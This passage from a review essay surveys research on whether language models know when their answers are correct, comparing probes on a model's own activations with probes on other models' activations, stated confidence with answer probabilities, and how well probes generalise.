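Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested the surface-cue objection most directly. They trained probes to predict whether a chat model would answer a question correctly, using activations recorded after the question and before any answer. One probe used the model's own activations, while others used those of different models given the same question and so had no access to the first model's internal state.

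The outside probes usually did as well. Ashuach and colleagues suspected this was because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a sign that one model will succeed is also a sign that the other will. Two models' results matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. The researchers therefore tested the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

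The table gives the AUROC of the probe on the model's own activations minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's activations, averaged over layers. TriviaQA and HotpotQA contain factual questions, and MATH contains mathematics problems.

| Chat model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, one model right | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, one model right | MATH, one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
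| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

Where the models differed on factual questions, a model's own activations had a small but statistically significant advantage. This advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the researchers' explanation that models differ in how well they retrieve facts from memory. There was no advantage on mathematics, and the researchers suggest this is because a problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which any model can detect.

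This is good evidence that some private information exists, but the test probably exaggerates how much. On questions where the models differ, the other model's success always means failure for the model being predicted, so any sign of success in the other model's activations pushes the outside probe towards the wrong prediction. Both kinds of probe also predict poorly on these questions. The published figures imply that both had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the full TriviaQA set, but that even a probe of the model's own activations reached only about 0.5 to 0.6 where the models differed.

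Because the probes stopped at the end of the question, they could not use information that appears only when a model writes its answer. Gemma 2 9B's answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.760 on Cacioli's trivia questions. The best outside probe reached about 0.75 for the same model on the same data set, so the answer probabilities may have added very little. For Llama the difference is larger, 0.833 compared with about 0.76. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different samples and marking methods, and slightly different versions of Llama.

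Whether the surface-cue objection defeats the premise depends on what self-knowledge requires. A student who has learned from past marks that she is weak at law knows something about herself, even though her teacher knows it too. If that counts as self-knowledge, a model that is less confident on law questions can have it too. If self-knowledge requires access that an observer lacks, the evidence supports only a small amount of it, on factual questions. Selective prediction works in either case, because a user who wants to avoid errors doesn't need to know where the ranking came from.

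### Information that models do not express

The medical-exam study gives the clearest evidence that chat models can have information they do not express. Nine chat models answered 2,522 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The researchers asked each model for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply, then compared the stated confidence with the probability the model assigned to the letter.

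| Chat model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, letter probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

The study's abstract gives slightly different ranges, 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.71 to 0.87 for letter probability. Letter probability did much better for every model, and it also did better on exams from China, Taiwan, France and India.

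Stated confidence did badly partly because the models nearly always gave a multiple of five above 80. A stated-confidence threshold of 98 would have kept 95% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's right answers and 91% of its wrong ones. In contrast, a threshold of 99% on Llama 3.1 70B's letter probability kept 66% of its right answers and under 10% of its wrong ones, so 96% of the answers kept were right.

The models stated their confidence after giving the answer letter, and a language model can draw on earlier activations when it writes later tokens. The information in the letter probabilities was therefore available to them, but they made little use of it. That information was not necessarily private to the models, since the letter probabilities may also have followed the difficulty of the questions.

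The study tested models from 2024, and newer ones can do better. For example, GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence ranked its answers well on the difficult rheumatology cases. Training can also help a model use its information better, as it did for the Qwen3 chat model that learned from examples when to say "yes" to its own answers.

Asking for the answer and the confidence together can make a model more confident in what it has just written. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in answers from their own turn, and that this increase was larger when they stated their confidence than when it was measured as the probability of "true". The increase averaged 18.1 points for stated percentages and 26.8 points for verbal phrases converted to a scale from 0 to 100. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) avoids this by asking a model the question in one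 conversation and whether it knows the answer in another. Its measure of self-knowledge, a type 2 d′, may be less reliable. Fleming and Lau warn that the usual form of that measure assumes confidence varies as much among right answers as among wrong ones. When that assumption fails, a change in bias can look like a change in sensitivity.

### Probes on base and chat models

If chat training erased information about truth from a model's activations, correcting the model's outputs later could not restore it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations of base and chat models judging simple statements such as "The city of New York is in the United States".

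They subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. This gives a direction, and a statement whose activations lie further along it is more likely to be true. For each test set, they derived the direction from five other sets on different topics. They then tested whether the direction from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B also worked in the chat version.

| Test set | Base model, own direction | Chat model, own direction | Chat model, base model's direction |
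|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical elements | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |
| Mean | 89.5% | 92.7% | 93.2% |

The direction found in the base model classified the chat model's activations as accurately as the chat model's own direction did. Adding it to the activations, or subtracting it, also moved the chat model's replies between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as the chat model's own direction did, so the model appears to use this information when asked whether a statement is true. Du and colleagues found similar results for Mistral 7B.

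This is strong evidence that chat training preserves a representation of truth for simple facts, even though Srey and colleagues found that output probabilities separated true statements from false ones less well after chat training. It is weaker evidence that a model can detect its own errors. If a model has mistakenly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will probably represent that statement as true, and a truth probe will then classify its wrong answer as true. Chi and colleagues (2025), cited by Ashuach and colleagues, found that a model's activations look the same when it retrieves a false fact as when it retrieves a true one. Testing self-knowledge directly would require training probes to predict when the base and chat versions answer incorrectly.

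Du and colleagues also tested whether entropy neurons explain the change in confidence. These are neurons in a model's last layer that make all its probabilities more or less extreme with little effect on which token comes first, much as a temperature does. Post-training could plausibly change only the scale of confidence by changing these neurons. The base and chat models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so the researchers concluded that these neurons do not explain the difference.

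A probe is useful to a developer only if it works on questions unlike those used to train it. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested this with four chat models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They paired each of 500 medical exam questions with its right answer and with a wrong one, and trained probes to tell the two apart. Because every question appears once with each, a predictor that used only the question would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Surface cues to difficulty and differences between subjects therefore cannot explain a better result.

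The probes worked almost as well on medical specialties they had not seen in training, where AUROC fell by about 0.03. When Mishra and colleagues rewrote the questions as clinical notes, patients' questions or casual messages, AUROC fell by about 0.10. It fell by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, although both cover the same field as the training questions. Differences in question format did not explain the drop, and they conclude that the probes partly learned features of the training data set. A probe's failure on a new data set does not prove that the model lacks the information, because another probe might find it.

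For these models, the linear probes also gave little information about an answer's correctness that a user could not get by asking the model. Their AUROC was 6 to 11 points higher than that of token entropy or agreement between repeated answers, but it only matched that of the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct.
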